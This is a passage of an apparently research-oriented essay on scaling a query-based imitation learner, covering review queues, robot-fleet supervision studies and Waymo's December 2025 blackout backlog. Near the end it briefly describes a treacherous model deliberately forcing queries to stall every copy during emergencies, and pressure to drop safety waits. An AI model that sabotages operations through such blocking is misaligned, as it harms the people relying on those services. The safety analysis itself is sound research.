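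A few very late answers do little harm, because the effect of delay depends on how many answers are outstanding. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) separates regret into a part that delay does not affect and a part due to drift while answers are outstanding. For one class of problems, it replaces the longest delay in an earlier bound with the largest number of outstanding observations, which may be far smaller. If the demonstrator overlooks one query for a month, the longest delay becomes at least a month, but the query adds only one to the number outstanding. If each copy stops when it asks, the number of outstanding answers, G, is never more than the number of copies, N.

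Research on active learning is also fairly reassuring about using old models. In *Para-active learning* (2013), Alekh Agarwal and colleagues had many machines search for informative examples in parallel, each using a slightly outdated version of a shared model. They found the method sound and effective in both theory and experiments. But it was meant to speed up training, and a seven-hour-old posterior in a fast-moving job is more than slightly outdated.

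*ActDroid* (2024) trained an Android malware detector on delayed labels, and it did nearly as well as models that got every label at once. The paper attributes this partly to training on samples unlike those the models had already seen. It measured how often the detector classified apps correctly, so the results give little information about rare, serious errors.

*Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023) points out that a model trained on labels that arrive d steps late is at least d steps behind. Its remedy is to train more on the labeled examples that most resemble the newest unlabeled ones. This may improve predictions, but an operator who used it to approximate the posterior would give some answers more weight than others, which the safety proof does not allow.

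### A review queue that the AI fills

When copies share a demonstrator, each query lengthens the wait for the next, whereas most of this theory treats delays as coming from outside. Lykouris and Weng (2024) analyze such a shared system in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. Their example is social media moderation. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or about four million posts per reviewer each month.

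In their model, at most one post arrives in each period. The AI sees only the post's type, such as text or video, while a human reviewer can see whether this particular post is harmful. The AI makes three decisions:

- whether to keep or remove the new post for now;
- whether to admit it to the review queue;
- which waiting post the reviewers should look at next.

A review takes a random amount of time, which depends on the type of post and the number of reviewers on duty. It corrects the AI's decision if that was wrong and gives the AI a label to learn from. Posts outside the queue never produce labels.

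The AI therefore acts first and accepts correction later, whereas a copy of the imitator stops. Waiting causes harm because a wrong decision stands until the review. Let r be the expected harm per period from the better of the two provisional decisions, and let ℓ be the post's lifetime, the number of periods in which people view it. Leaving a post out of the queue causes r × ℓ of harm on average. Admitting it causes an average harm of r for each period of waiting and delays the posts behind it.

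The AI does badly if it never asks for a review, and also if it sends every post to review. Suppose a post arrives in every period and the reviewers finish one every two periods on average. If the AI never asks, its average loss exceeds that of an idealized benchmark with the same review capacity by at least rℓ/2. If it always asks, the queue grows without end, and the excess is at least rℓ/6. In both cases, the excess grows in proportion to the lifetime.

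Lykouris and Weng's rule, BACID, takes the queue into account. It admits a post of a given type if

β × r × ℓ ≥ the number of posts of that type already waiting,

where β is 1/√(K × ℓ_max), K is the number of types and ℓ_max the longest lifetime. The reviewers then turn to the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed, oldest post first. With this rule, the excess loss grows only with the square root of the longest lifetime, and they prove that no deterministic policy with fixed rules can improve on this rate. In a simulation of 500,000 periods in which the number of reviewers kept switching between nine and two, the excess stayed close to zero, while policies that ignored the queue did much worse.

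BACID assumes that the AI knows how harmful each type tends to be. If the AI has to learn this, a standard approach is to use optimistic estimates, which overstate the benefit of reviewing unfamiliar types. Lykouris and Weng show that this can fail. In one simulation, text posts were harmful half the time and had a lifetime of 10,000 periods, while videos were harmful 95% of the time and had a lifetime of 1,000. With two types, β is about 0.007. The rule admits text posts until about 36 are waiting, but it admits no more than eight videos, even with the most optimistic estimate. The text queue was always longer, so the reviewers never reached a video in 100,000 periods. With no labels for videos, the AI kept them all on the platform.

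The solution is a separate queue that holds one post, which the reviewers take before anything else. If the AI can't yet tell whether a type of post is harmful on average, and this queue is empty, the next post of that type goes there. The number of posts sent there grows only logarithmically with running time, so they use little of the reviewers' capacity. With this queue, the AI in the same simulation soon learned that videos were harmful.

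Another version handles many types by learning from the features they share. Lykouris and Weng use two rules here to limit the damage from late labels. The admission rule caps the length of each queue, and reviewers take posts in order of arrival within groups that need similar review times. When a post arrives, at most a fixed number of earlier labels in its group can then be missing. The errors add up as they would with a constant delay of that length, which adds a separate term to the total rather than multiplying it.

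The cap on missing labels is easy to reproduce with many copies of an imitator, because copies that stop cannot overfill the queue. The admission rule is harder to adapt because it skips a review when the queue is long, and the imitator's guarantee requires a query whenever its query rule selects one. As with the videos, some questions may also never get an answer. If the demonstrator always works on the largest group of similar queries, a copy with an unusual question can stay blocked while the imitator learns nothing about that kind of case. Reserving one place at the front of the queue for such a question would reduce the number of answers she gives by a few a day.

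Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers never make mistakes and that how harmful each type is doesn't change over time, and they leave both issues to future work. An imitator aims to do what its demonstrator would do, so she doesn't always have to be right. But even after a day of merged and postponed questions, she must give the same answers she would have given without the queue.

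## Ordering the queue and adding demonstrators

When several copies have stopped, the demonstrator has to choose which query to answer next. Suppose she starts the day at the travel agency with these four queries waiting.

| Query, in order of arrival | Answering time | Query probability | Cost of waiting per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa rules for a trip next month | 20 min | 0.3 | $0.10 |
| Client stranded at an airport | 10 min | 0.2 | $5.00 |
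| Choice of seats | 2 min | 0.1 | $0.50 |
| Dog traveling in the hold, a new kind of request | 8 min | 0.9 | $1.00 |

| She answers first | Average time to an answer | Total cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| the oldest query | 30.5 min | $208 |
| the most uncertain | 28.5 min | $221 |
| the most dangerous to delay | 22 min | $82 |
| the shortest | 18 min | $115 |
| the highest cost per minute of answering time | 20.5 min | $80 |

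The last rule ranks queries by the harm from waiting divided by the answering time, highest first. By a standard result in scheduling, this order minimizes the total harm from waiting for any fixed set of queries. Only the danger of waiting matters, because a copy that has stopped can't make a mistake. The estimates of harm and answering time should depend on the case and not on the expected answer, since an order that depends on the answers biases the posterior.

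When the queue never empties, the order affects only which copies wait. With 100 copies in the main example, 12 are at work on average and the average response time is 440 minutes, whatever the order. Suppose nine queries in ten take just under three minutes and the tenth takes 25, so the average is still five. If the demonstrator always takes short queries first, copies with short queries get an answer in about half an hour, but those with long ones wait almost three days. Any rule other than order of arrival therefore needs a maximum age, after which a query goes to the front.

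The order can also affect how fast the imitator learns, and robot experiments have tested this.

### Fleet-DAgger

Hoque and colleagues study N robots that do separate instances of the same task and share one control policy, supervised by M humans, where M is much smaller than N. Each human can help only one robot at a time, either by taking over the controls, which produces training data, or by resetting a stuck robot, which doesn't. A robot that gets no help continues on its own unless it is stuck. The queue order therefore determines which robots get help at all, whereas a blocked copy of the imitator always gets its answer eventually.

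Fleet-DAgger is a family of rules for assigning the humans. At every time step, a rule of this kind does the following:

1. It gives each robot a priority score, based on the robot's situation and the current policy.
2. It leaves each human with the same robot until a minimum time has passed, and for longer if that robot still has a high score.
3. It sends each free human to the robot with the highest score among those without help.
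4. It sends nobody to a robot with a score of zero, even if a human is free.

The measure of success is the return on human effort:

(M/N) × total reward of the fleet / (1 + total human time).

In the experiments, each completed task counts as a reward of one, and human time is measured in hundreds of time steps. If 100 robots with ten humans complete 2,000 tasks using 5,000 steps of help, the return is 0.1 × 2,000/51 = 3.9. If they use half as much help and complete only 1,500 tasks, the return rises to 5.8. The measure suits an operator who pays for human time, but it doesn't count accidents, and using it to judge an imitator would reward copies for asking for less help.

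Hoque and colleagues' own rule, C.U.R., sends human help first to stuck robots, then to uncertain ones, and then to those at risk of getting stuck. In the simulations, uncertainty means disagreement among several neural networks trained on different parts of the data. For an initial period, C.U.R. leaves stuck robots alone so that the humans spend their time teaching instead of picking up robots that will soon fall again. The fleet did worse in tests without this initial period.

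Each simulation had 100 robots and ten supervisors and lasted 10,000 time steps, with three runs per rule. The tasks were walking on two legs (Humanoid), walking on four legs (Anymal) and turning a cube in a robot hand (AllegroHand). The supervisors were trained programs instead of people. During training, C.U.R. completed more tasks than the other rules in all three environments and achieved up to 8.8 times the other rules' return on human effort. Hoque and colleagues then ran the trained policies for another 10,000 steps with no human help except resets.

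| Rule during training | Humanoid: successes / resets | Anymal: successes / resets | AllegroHand: successes / resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed recordings, no help | 0 / 11,925 | 33 / 1,134 | 70 / 523 |
| Random order | 746 / 340 | 207 / 232 | 7,360 / 2,954 |
| Uncertain first, then stuck | 618 / 570 | 257 / 109 | 3,032 / 1,765 |
| Uncertain or likely to fail first, then stuck | not run | not run | 4,296 / 1,398 |
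| C.U.R. | 771 / 289 | 257 / 64 | 6,033 / 2,344 |
| *The supervisor program itself* | *894 / 115* | *293 / 1* | *21,609 / 1,202* |

Random order did better than uncertainty-first in two of the three tasks, and in the robot hand task it did better than every other rule. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Hoque and colleagues set the random rule to use about as much human time as C.U.R., while the uncertainty-first rule had its own threshold and may have gathered less data. Still, the most uncertain query may not be the one that teaches the imitator most. Order of arrival also ignores uncertainty, so it may not be a bad choice for learning.

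The minimum length of each intervention also mattered. A minimum of five steps gave a better return than a minimum of one, which let the humans leave too early, or 20 or more, which kept them longer than necessary. A demonstrator might likewise make a few consecutive decisions for one copy before turning to the next.

In a physical trial, four robot arms pushed cubes to target positions, with two people helping over the internet. Each of four rules ran three times for 250 steps, for a total of 12,000 pushes. C.U.R. again had the most successes and the fewest resets, but only by a small margin. Each robot chose among four pushes, and its uncertainty was measured by how evenly a single network spread its probability over them. Hoque and colleagues suggest that this measure was a poorer guide with real people, who choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, so a robot can be very uncertain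 without needing help. The imitator's query probability should not have this problem, because a person's random choices alone don't raise it.

Prioritizing by uncertainty worked better in later work. In *IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023), 100 simulated arms stacked cubes with help from ten supervisor programs. The arms completed 26.7 stacks on average when those most uncertain, by the paper's improved measure, got help first, and none when help was assigned at random, apparently with the same amount of human time. The policy was fixed during this test, so the result applies to rescuing robots, not to teaching them. Together, the two studies suggest that uncertainty is a fairly good guide to which robots need help now, but a less reliable guide to which answers will improve the policy.

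### Arranging when copies need help

The queue would be shorter if copies needed help at different times. In the main example, with 13 copies, perfectly timed requests would reduce the average response time from 17 minutes to 5 and raise the number of copies at work from 10 to 12.

*Coordinated Multi-Robot Shared Autonomy Based on Scheduling and Demonstrations* (Hagenow, Senft and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that schedules two surface-sanding robots so that they don't need human help at the same moment. This matters because a robot can't stop halfway through a sanding pass to wait. An expert first demonstrates the task several times, and a robot may need correction where the expert's actions vary. The system estimates the chance of a correction at each point in the task and updates the estimate after every run. It then searches for a starting delay and working speeds that keep at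 least one robot unlikely to need correction at every moment, even if corrections slow the other down.

In simulation, the two robots at first worked almost one after the other. Over 300 runs, the system learned which parts needed no correction, and the robots began to alternate, one sanding a difficult strip while the other moved between strips. In a pilot study, ten people supervised real robots both one at a time and on the final schedule. The schedule shortened the total time but increased idle time, and the amount of paint removed did not differ significantly (p = 0.17).

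A safety weakness of the method is that the operator can no longer correct the robot in parts of the task that the system treats as confident, so the system can't detect its errors there. The method also needs repetitive work in which the difficult parts come at known points. If a copy queries with the same small probability at every decision, its queries come without warning and can't be scheduled. Hagenow and colleagues leave larger fleets to future work.

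But the operator can always choose when each copy starts. In *A Confidence-Based Approach to Multi-Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Chernova and Veloso, 2009), one teacher trained up to seven robot dogs that asked for help when unsure. The average wait rose from two seconds with one robot to 12 seconds with seven. Waits were longest at the start, when every robot was a beginner, and with seven robots the teacher once faced three and a half minutes of continuous requests. Chernova and Veloso suggest introducing the robots at different times. Each robot learned only from its own demonstrations, so seven needed nearly 300 in total. Copies that share a posterior can avoid most of these demonstrations if their starts are staggered, because later copies already have the earlier answers.

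Sharing helps less if the copies have different roles in a team. In *R2BC* (Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues, 2025), one person teaches a team by controlling each robot in turn while the others follow what they have learned so far. The person thus shows each robot how to work with imperfect teammates. In four simulated tasks with two or three robots, this did as well as or better than learning from a program that demonstrated all the robots' actions at once, nearly perfectly, and so rarely showed how to recover from a mistake.

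*Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its method needs 30 to 50 demonstrations per robot, so a team of 100 robots with different roles would need 3,000 to 5,000. The robots don't ask for help, and while waiting their turn they act on whatever they have learned, so the imitator's guarantee doesn't cover them. The method could be useful for training a team before the copies start real work.

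### One queue or several

An operator who still has too many queries can hire more demonstrators. The demonstrators can share one queue, with each query going to whoever is free, or have separate queues, each serving its own group of copies. The table extends the finite-source calculation to several demonstrators, again with 60 minutes between queries and five minutes per answer.

| Demonstrators | Copies | Separate queues: working | Separate queues: R in minutes | Shared queue: working | Shared queue: R in minutes |
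|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 16.8 | 11.6 | 17.5 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 26 | 20.3 | 16.9 | 21.3 | 13.2 |
| 2 | 200 | 24 | 440 | 24 | 440 |
| 5 | 50 | 41.9 | 11.6 | 45.2 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 65 | 50.7 | 16.9 | 55.7 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 500 | 60 | 440 | 60 | 440 |

Separate queues waste time when one demonstrator is idle while queries wait for another. With five demonstrators and 65 copies, a shared queue cuts the average wait before a demonstrator starts on a query from 11.9 minutes to 5.1. With 500 copies, all five demonstrators are always busy, so sharing a queue gains nothing.

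Adding people also helps less once there are enough to keep up. Hoque and colleagues varied the number of supervisors for their 100 simulated robots from one to 50. In the two walking tasks, a single supervisor was constantly resetting robots, which got stuck faster than one person could free them. Ten supervisors gave the highest return on human effort, and 50 achieved about as many successes as 25.

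### Several people are several policies

Fleet-DAgger assumes that all the humans would make the same choices. Real demonstrators make different choices, so the imitator learns a mixture of their behavior that may not match that of any one of them.

Suppose the travel agency has two demonstrators. Anna books a flight before she has the client's passport details, but always phones the same day to check the name. Ben waits for the details before booking, so he never phones. Neither issues a ticket with an unchecked name. But if each decision is equally likely to go to Anna or Ben, half of the clients get Anna's early booking, and half of those get no call because the second decision goes to Ben. A quarter of the tickets then have an unchecked name.

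An imitator trained on their answers will learn to do the same. Cohen and colleagues' theorem still applies if the list includes a true model of the pair, but it compares the copies with the pair instead of with one person. The result that unlikely events stay unlikely offers no protection, because the event is already likely when the pair is in charge. The least careful person also matters more. If one of five demonstrators takes a dangerous shortcut in one case in 20 and the others never do, the group takes it in one case in 100, and every copy may do so at the same rate.

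Adding demonstrators also shrinks the prior weight of the true model. If the true model of each of five people has a weight of one in a million, and their habits have nothing in common, the true model of all five has a weight of about one in 10³⁰. The query threshold, alpha, has to be smaller than that. People with the same training share many habits, so the real weight should be much larger, but it is hard to estimate.

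The simplest solution is to record who gave each answer and to assign every client to one demonstrator. The client's copy then imitates only that person and sends queries only to them. With five demonstrators and 65 copies, having separate queues reduces the number of copies at work from 55.7 to 50.7, or by 9%, and increases the response time by about seven minutes. That loss seems acceptable, since it lets the operator say whom each copy imitates. The demonstrators can still share a queue for questions where a test shows that they all give the same answers.

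Datta and colleagues address a different problem, that of a policy averaging the actions it has seen. In one simulation, a robot has to go around an obstacle, and half of 100 demonstrations pass above it and half below. An ordinary imitator averages the two routes, goes straight ahead and gets stuck. Their method learns a score for every possible action, so up and down can both score well while straight ahead scores badly. To measure uncertainty, it trains two of these models and checks how far their preferences differ. The robot asks for help when the difference is large, so having two good routes is not enough to trigger a request.

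In the physical experiment, two people supervised four robot arms pushing cubes around an obstacle. When both routes were equally long, one supervisor always pushed clockwise and the other counterclockwise. The figures are averages over three trials of 150 steps.

| Method | Successes | Resets | Return on human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages actions, fixed recordings | 2.0 | 51.0 | – |
| Scores actions, fixed recordings | 20.3 | 35.3 | – |
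| Averages actions, asks for help | 7.0 | 47.3 | 0.13 |
| Scores actions, asks for help (IIFL) | 36.3 | 37.0 | 0.71 |

Choosing an action by scoring took the robot 82 times as long as ordinary imitation, though still only about half a second. The method also assumes that every supervisor is nearly optimal. The imitator described here already avoids averaging, since it learns a probability for each action. But neither method would prevent the unchecked tickets, because Anna's early booking and Ben's not phoning are each good choices within their own way of working, and the error comes from combining them.

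### Replacing the demonstrator with an assistant model

An operator could have another program give most of the answers instead of hiring people. *Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot arm. A person demonstrates a task once. An assistant program then uses pretrained vision models to find the same objects in each new scene, and shifts the recorded movement to fit. It supplies most of the remaining training data, both in the initial demonstrations and while the learning robot practices. The person watches and takes over only when the task is about to fail.

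Across two simulated and two physical tasks, the person's share of actions fell nine- to tenfold, while success rates stayed within four percentage points of three standard methods. Ten people took part, and five of them also did the physical tasks. They rated their workload at 25 to 38 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 57 to 82 for the best of the standard methods. With 80 demonstrations, the trained robot succeeded more often than the assistant, 98% against 92% in one task and 94% against 89% in the other.

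The method reduces how much the person has to do, but she still has to watch for just as long. One person can't watch 100 copies for signs of failure, so the saving would not carry over to a large group unless the copies could reliably detect trouble themselves.

A more basic problem is that the system no longer learns mainly from a human. In the first phase of the two simulated tasks, the person supplied only 4.6% and 2.8% of the actions. This hardly matters for a task like putting a cup on a hook, where anyone can see whether it worked. But it is serious if the operator relies on Cohen and Hutter's argument that an imitator is safe because a human would not do certain things. An imitator trained on the assistant's answers is limited to what the assistant would do, and a single demonstration is little evidence of what the human would do in an unusual case.

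Mislabeling the assistant's answers as the demonstrator's can do damage quickly. In the refund example with alpha at 0.001, four approvals in a row push model C out of the top set, and all four could come from an assistant without the clerk ever seeing the requests. The guarantee would then no longer apply, because it assumes that the clerk gave the answers.

If the operator believes that a good assistant predicts the demonstrator's choices, a safer way to use it is to add it to the imitator's list of models of her, with its own prior weight. Her real answers will raise that weight if the assistant predicts them well. If it predicts them much better than the other models do, those models drop out of the top set and the imitator queries her less often, without anyone treating the assistant as human. The assistant can also save her time by gathering the facts of a case, but it should probably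 not propose an answer, since a busy person may simply accept it.

### Answers under load

All the calculations so far assume that a demonstrator's answers are equally good however many she gives. The available experiments don't test this assumption directly for a long queue, but they suggest that how questions reach a person affects both speed and errors.

*Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of ordering questions. Twenty-six people, split into two equal groups, used a joystick to show a simulated robot arm how to push a cube past an obstacle. Each person had to give ten successful demonstrations from starting positions that the robot chose. For one group, the robot asked about the positions where it was most uncertain, so it often jumped between different situations. For the other, it began near the goal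 and moved gradually to harder positions.

| Median per person | Most uncertain first | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|
| Total time (same units for both groups) | 5.95 | 2.35 |
| Failed attempts | 11 | 5 |

Everyone in the easy-to-hard group finished faster than anyone in the other group. The two groups did not report significantly different workloads, so a demonstrator's own impression may be a poor warning that her work is getting worse. It's unclear from the study how much of the effect comes from less switching, because demonstrations that start near the goal are also shorter and easier. An operator can't replace a client's difficult question with an easy one, but can put similar questions next to each other, as long as urgent ones still come first.

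In the same study, seven of the 13 people in the easy-to-hard group and five of the 13 in the other group said they chose their demonstrations differently after being asked the questions. An imitator's queries could affect its demonstrator in the same way, which would break part of the fairness assumption.

Mattson and colleagues provide some evidence about dividing a demonstrator's attention. In physical tests, they compared teaching three robots in turn with controlling all three at once, using two game controllers. The person controlling all three often attended to only one or two. Each method used 240 demonstrations per task. The robots taught in turn scored 5.9 times as high at pushing a block together (p = 0.013) and 3.25 times as high at reaching separate goals, but with only five starting arrangements the second difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The researchers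 gave all the demonstrations themselves, and the two methods trained the robots differently, so poor demonstrations explain only part of the gap. The result is still a good reason to show a demonstrator one query at a time, however long the queue.

Even a small loss of quality matters because the copies repeat it. If a demonstrator with a long queue cuts her answering time from five minutes to four, the largest number of copies that can be at work rises from 12 to 15. If she now makes a slip in one answer in 20, she makes less than one slip an hour at 15 answers an hour. But if each copy makes 60 decisions per query, the copies make almost 900 decisions an hour by themselves. Once they have learned her new habits, they may make the same kind of slip up to 44 times an hour. The theorem doesn't count these as errors because it compares the copies with what she actually does, including her slips.

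If the record it learns from includes the time of day or the backlog, the imitator may also learn that the demonstrator is careless only when the queue is long. This would limit the damage in quiet periods, but in busy periods, when the most copies are working on their own, they would still choose as she does in a hurry.

An operator can test for this by having the demonstrator answer a sample of old queries again when she is rested, without seeing her first answers. Some answers will differ anyway, because people don't always choose the same way, so the sample should include queries from both quiet and busy periods. Suppose she re-answers 300 queries from each period, and changes 5% of her answers from quiet periods and 12% from busy ones. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, and it suggests that the load changed about 7% of her answers in busy periods.

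The operator can then leave answers from busy periods out of the training data and use them only for the copies that asked. As with late answers, this doesn't weaken the guarantee against losing the true model, provided that the operator decides what to leave out based on the backlog and not on the answers themselves. But the imitator will learn more slowly, so queries will stay frequent for longer. If most periods are busy, little training data will remain, and the operator will have to run fewer copies.

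## Preparing for surges when many copies are unsure at once

The waiting times calculated so far mostly assume that copies become unsure at unrelated times. But copies that share a posterior are unsure about the same situations, and copies that work in the same city or market encounter the same events. When something happens that the demonstrator's past answers don't cover, every copy that encounters it is likely to be unsure, and most of them may ask within minutes.

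### A quiet queue and a sudden surge

Suppose 100 copies have learned their job so well that each sends only one query per 1,000 hours of work. Together they send one every ten hours. The demonstrator takes five minutes per answer, so she is busy less than 1% of the time, and if the queries were independent, a copy would almost never wait behind another. Then a new law takes effect overnight and all 100 copies ask at once. As with the bankrupt airline, the last copy gets its answer after 500 minutes and the average one after about 250, however light the load was in the previous months.

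If N copies ask at once and the demonstrator answers each query separately, taking time S for each, the last answer comes after N × S and the average answer after (N + 1) × S/2. The copies are blocked for a total of N × (N + 1) × S/2, so ten times as many copies lose roughly 100 times as much working time. The times in the table are for a demonstrator who takes five minutes per answer and never takes a break.

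| Copies that ask at once | Average wait | Longest wait | Total time blocked | People needed to answer all within 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 min | 50 min | 4.6 hours | 2 |
| 100 | 4.2 hours | 8.3 hours | 421 hours | 17 |
| 1,000 | 42 hours | 83 hours | 41,700 hours | 167 |
| 10,000 | 17 days | 35 days | 4.2 million hours | 1,667 |

An average over a long period hides all this. If the 100 copies run around the clock for a year, they send about 876 ordinary queries, each with a response time of about five minutes. One surge adds 100 queries and raises the average for the year to about half an hour, which is much longer than the ordinary response time and much shorter than the average during the surge.

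The earlier rollout rule, which allows up to Z/S copies, does not protect against surges. At that limit, a surge that reaches every copy takes N × S = Z to answer, so the worst surge lasts longer when copies normally work longer between queries. If each answer takes 5 minutes, the worst surge lasts one hour with 12 copies (Z = 60 minutes) and eight hours with 96 copies (Z = 480 minutes). If the longest tolerable wait is W, the operator also needs N to be at most W/S, and this limit does not rise as the imitator learns. For a one-hour wait, the limit is 12 copies, unless one answer can serve many of them.

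A surge can also prolong itself when waiting clients send follow-up messages. Suppose each client writes again every two hours, and another copy picks up the new message and has to ask the demonstrator about it too. A backlog of 24 queries then produces 12 more per hour, which is as many as the demonstrator can answer. Above 24, the backlog keeps growing even after the event that started it is over. Attaching each new message to the client's open query prevents this.

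Normal operation gives little warning of a surge. Brooker (2019) makes a similar point about large computer systems. Unrelated failures happen all the time, so normal operation constantly tests how the system handles them. Failures with a common cause are rare, so the system's response to them is seldom tested, and they cause sudden bursts of traffic if the parts of the system respond by contacting a central controller.

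### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on December 20, 2025. According to Smart Cities Dive, the utility said the outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, with about 130,000 customers affected. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had about 1,000 cars in the city, Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

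A Waymo car treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, so it can usually cross by itself, but sometimes it asks a remote assistant for confirmation and waits for the reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. For the first few hours, the cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed, leaving some cars stopped at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

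Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, so the total is not a count of unanswered requests. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers in a summary to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure counts stops, not cars. Waymo at first declined to give the regulator any figure, citing trade secrets, as Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

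*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Others held up firefighters at two scenes, including the substation.

Waymo's phone line for emergency services was also overwhelmed. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, with one call lasting 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, Waymo blamed the surge in requests for both the slow hotline and the slow answers to cars at a city hearing in March 2026. An operator's separate channels can therefore fail at the same time, including the one outsiders use to report that a machine is blocking the road.

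Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, who called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggests that the cars may have lost their wireless connection or rejected the advice they received. He also suspects that requests were poorly sorted and assigned, which could make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. Waymo's account of a backlog fits this last explanation best, though it doesn't describe how the queue worked. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In such a jam, the order of answers matters a great deal, because a car at the back can't move, even with an answer, until the cars ahead of it do.

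Waymo then changed when its cars ask for confirmation. It said it had set up the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages but needed adjusting to its current scale. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context at dark signals. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, Wang (2026) quotes Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, as saying that in such cases the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

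### How many people were there to answer?

As of February 17, 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one assistant for every 43 cars, though not all the cars are on the road at once. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo said that the assistants work from four sites in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, and that a reply takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Waymo plans staffing from expected trips and from past requests by city and time of day, which works for ordinary days but cannot predict a blackout.

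Even the total for the day would not have looked alarming. If each of 7,000 crossings had led to a request, and each confirmation took an assistant 30 seconds, 70 assistants could have dealt with them all in 50 minutes. The assistants also had other requests to answer, some may have lacked the right training, and the 7,000 excludes cars that never got across. Still, the timing of the requests and the handling of the queue probably mattered at least as much as the number of requests.

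Nobody outside the companies can do this calculation properly. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven developers of driverless vehicles how often their remote staff step in, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

One proposed remedy was a California bill that, in the version analyzed in the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), required at least one remote assistant for every five passenger cars. If 43 cars with one assistant all ask at once and each answer takes 30 seconds, the last car waits 21.5 minutes. With five cars it waits 2.5 minutes, so the ratio would help in a surge. But the study the committee cites, by Bogg and Birrell, found that five to seven vehicles is the best number for one person to watch continuously. Waymo's assistants only answer requests, so we can't infer from this finding how many of them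 a surge would require.

California's motor vehicle department adopted new rules in April 2026. Since July, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. They must also report when a stopped car needs retrieval or a human driver, and whether several of their cars needed this at once, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). This doesn't cover a car that waits 20 minutes for advice and then drives on. In the great majority of the blackout stops, the car eventually drove on, so these reports would miss most of a similar surge.

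### What the cars have in common with an imitator

Waymo's cars can overload the people who help them in the same way that copies of an imitator can, but a Waymo car doesn't try to reproduce one person's choices. Its assistants give advice, which the car can reject, and Waymo says that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an assistant replies. A copy that has chosen to query the demonstrator must wait for the answer, or the imitator's guarantee fails, so on this count an imitator would do worse in a blackout than the cars did.

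But an imitator learns from each answer. Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that a confirmation at one intersection made the next car less likely to ask, and Waymo addressed the problem later by making changes to the whole fleet. If copies share a posterior, the first few answers about dark signals could resolve the uncertainty for all of them that evening. Without this learning, each car can ask again at every dark signal, so the surge continues for as long as the power is out.

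The imitator also has only one demonstrator, so it can't shift work to another site when she is overwhelmed. Waymo can call on any assistant with the right training.

### Could all the careful systems stop together?

In a 2021 comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Paul Christiano asked about a much larger version of this problem, in which all the aligned systems might block at once. In San Francisco, one company's cars got stuck in part of the city, and people could still drive around many of them. If imitators ran the taxis, the pharmacies, the payment systems and the repair of the power grid, an earthquake might be new to all of them. Giving each service its own demonstrator and posterior would not prevent this, because none of the demonstrators would have given answers about such an earthquake before.

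Suppose ten services are each blocked 1% of the time. If the blocks are independent, all ten services will practically never be blocked together. But if half of each service's blocked time comes from the same shocks, all ten are blocked together 0.5% of the time, or almost two days a year. These shared blocks would also tend to come when people need the services most.

The people who answer queries may depend on the blocked services. A demonstrator can't reach her desk if a blocked copy is driving her there, or send answers over a phone network that another copy has stopped repairing. The blackout caused a mild form of this problem. According to Axios, it knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals, and some of Waymo's own facilities lost power.

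Christiano's phrase "all the aligned systems" suggests a further danger, because systems that never ask would keep running through the crisis. Their operators would seem to provide better service, and operators of careful systems would be under pressure to stop making their imitators wait for answers just when the imitators are most uncertain.

A treacherous model could also cause a block deliberately by forcing a query, as described earlier. When copies share a posterior, the model's disagreement can stop every copy that faces the same decision before the first answer arrives. Michael Cohen expects such models to choose especially valuable moments, which might well include emergencies.

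It still seems unlikely that everything would be blocked at once. An unfamiliar event doesn't cause a query if the plausible models agree on what the demonstrator would do, and people follow many general rules that also apply in emergencies. Work such as translating a contract may hardly change after an earthquake. It is much easier to imagine an event blocking the services in one city or one market, and the blackout came close to doing that to Waymo's cars.

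### Preparations and their limits

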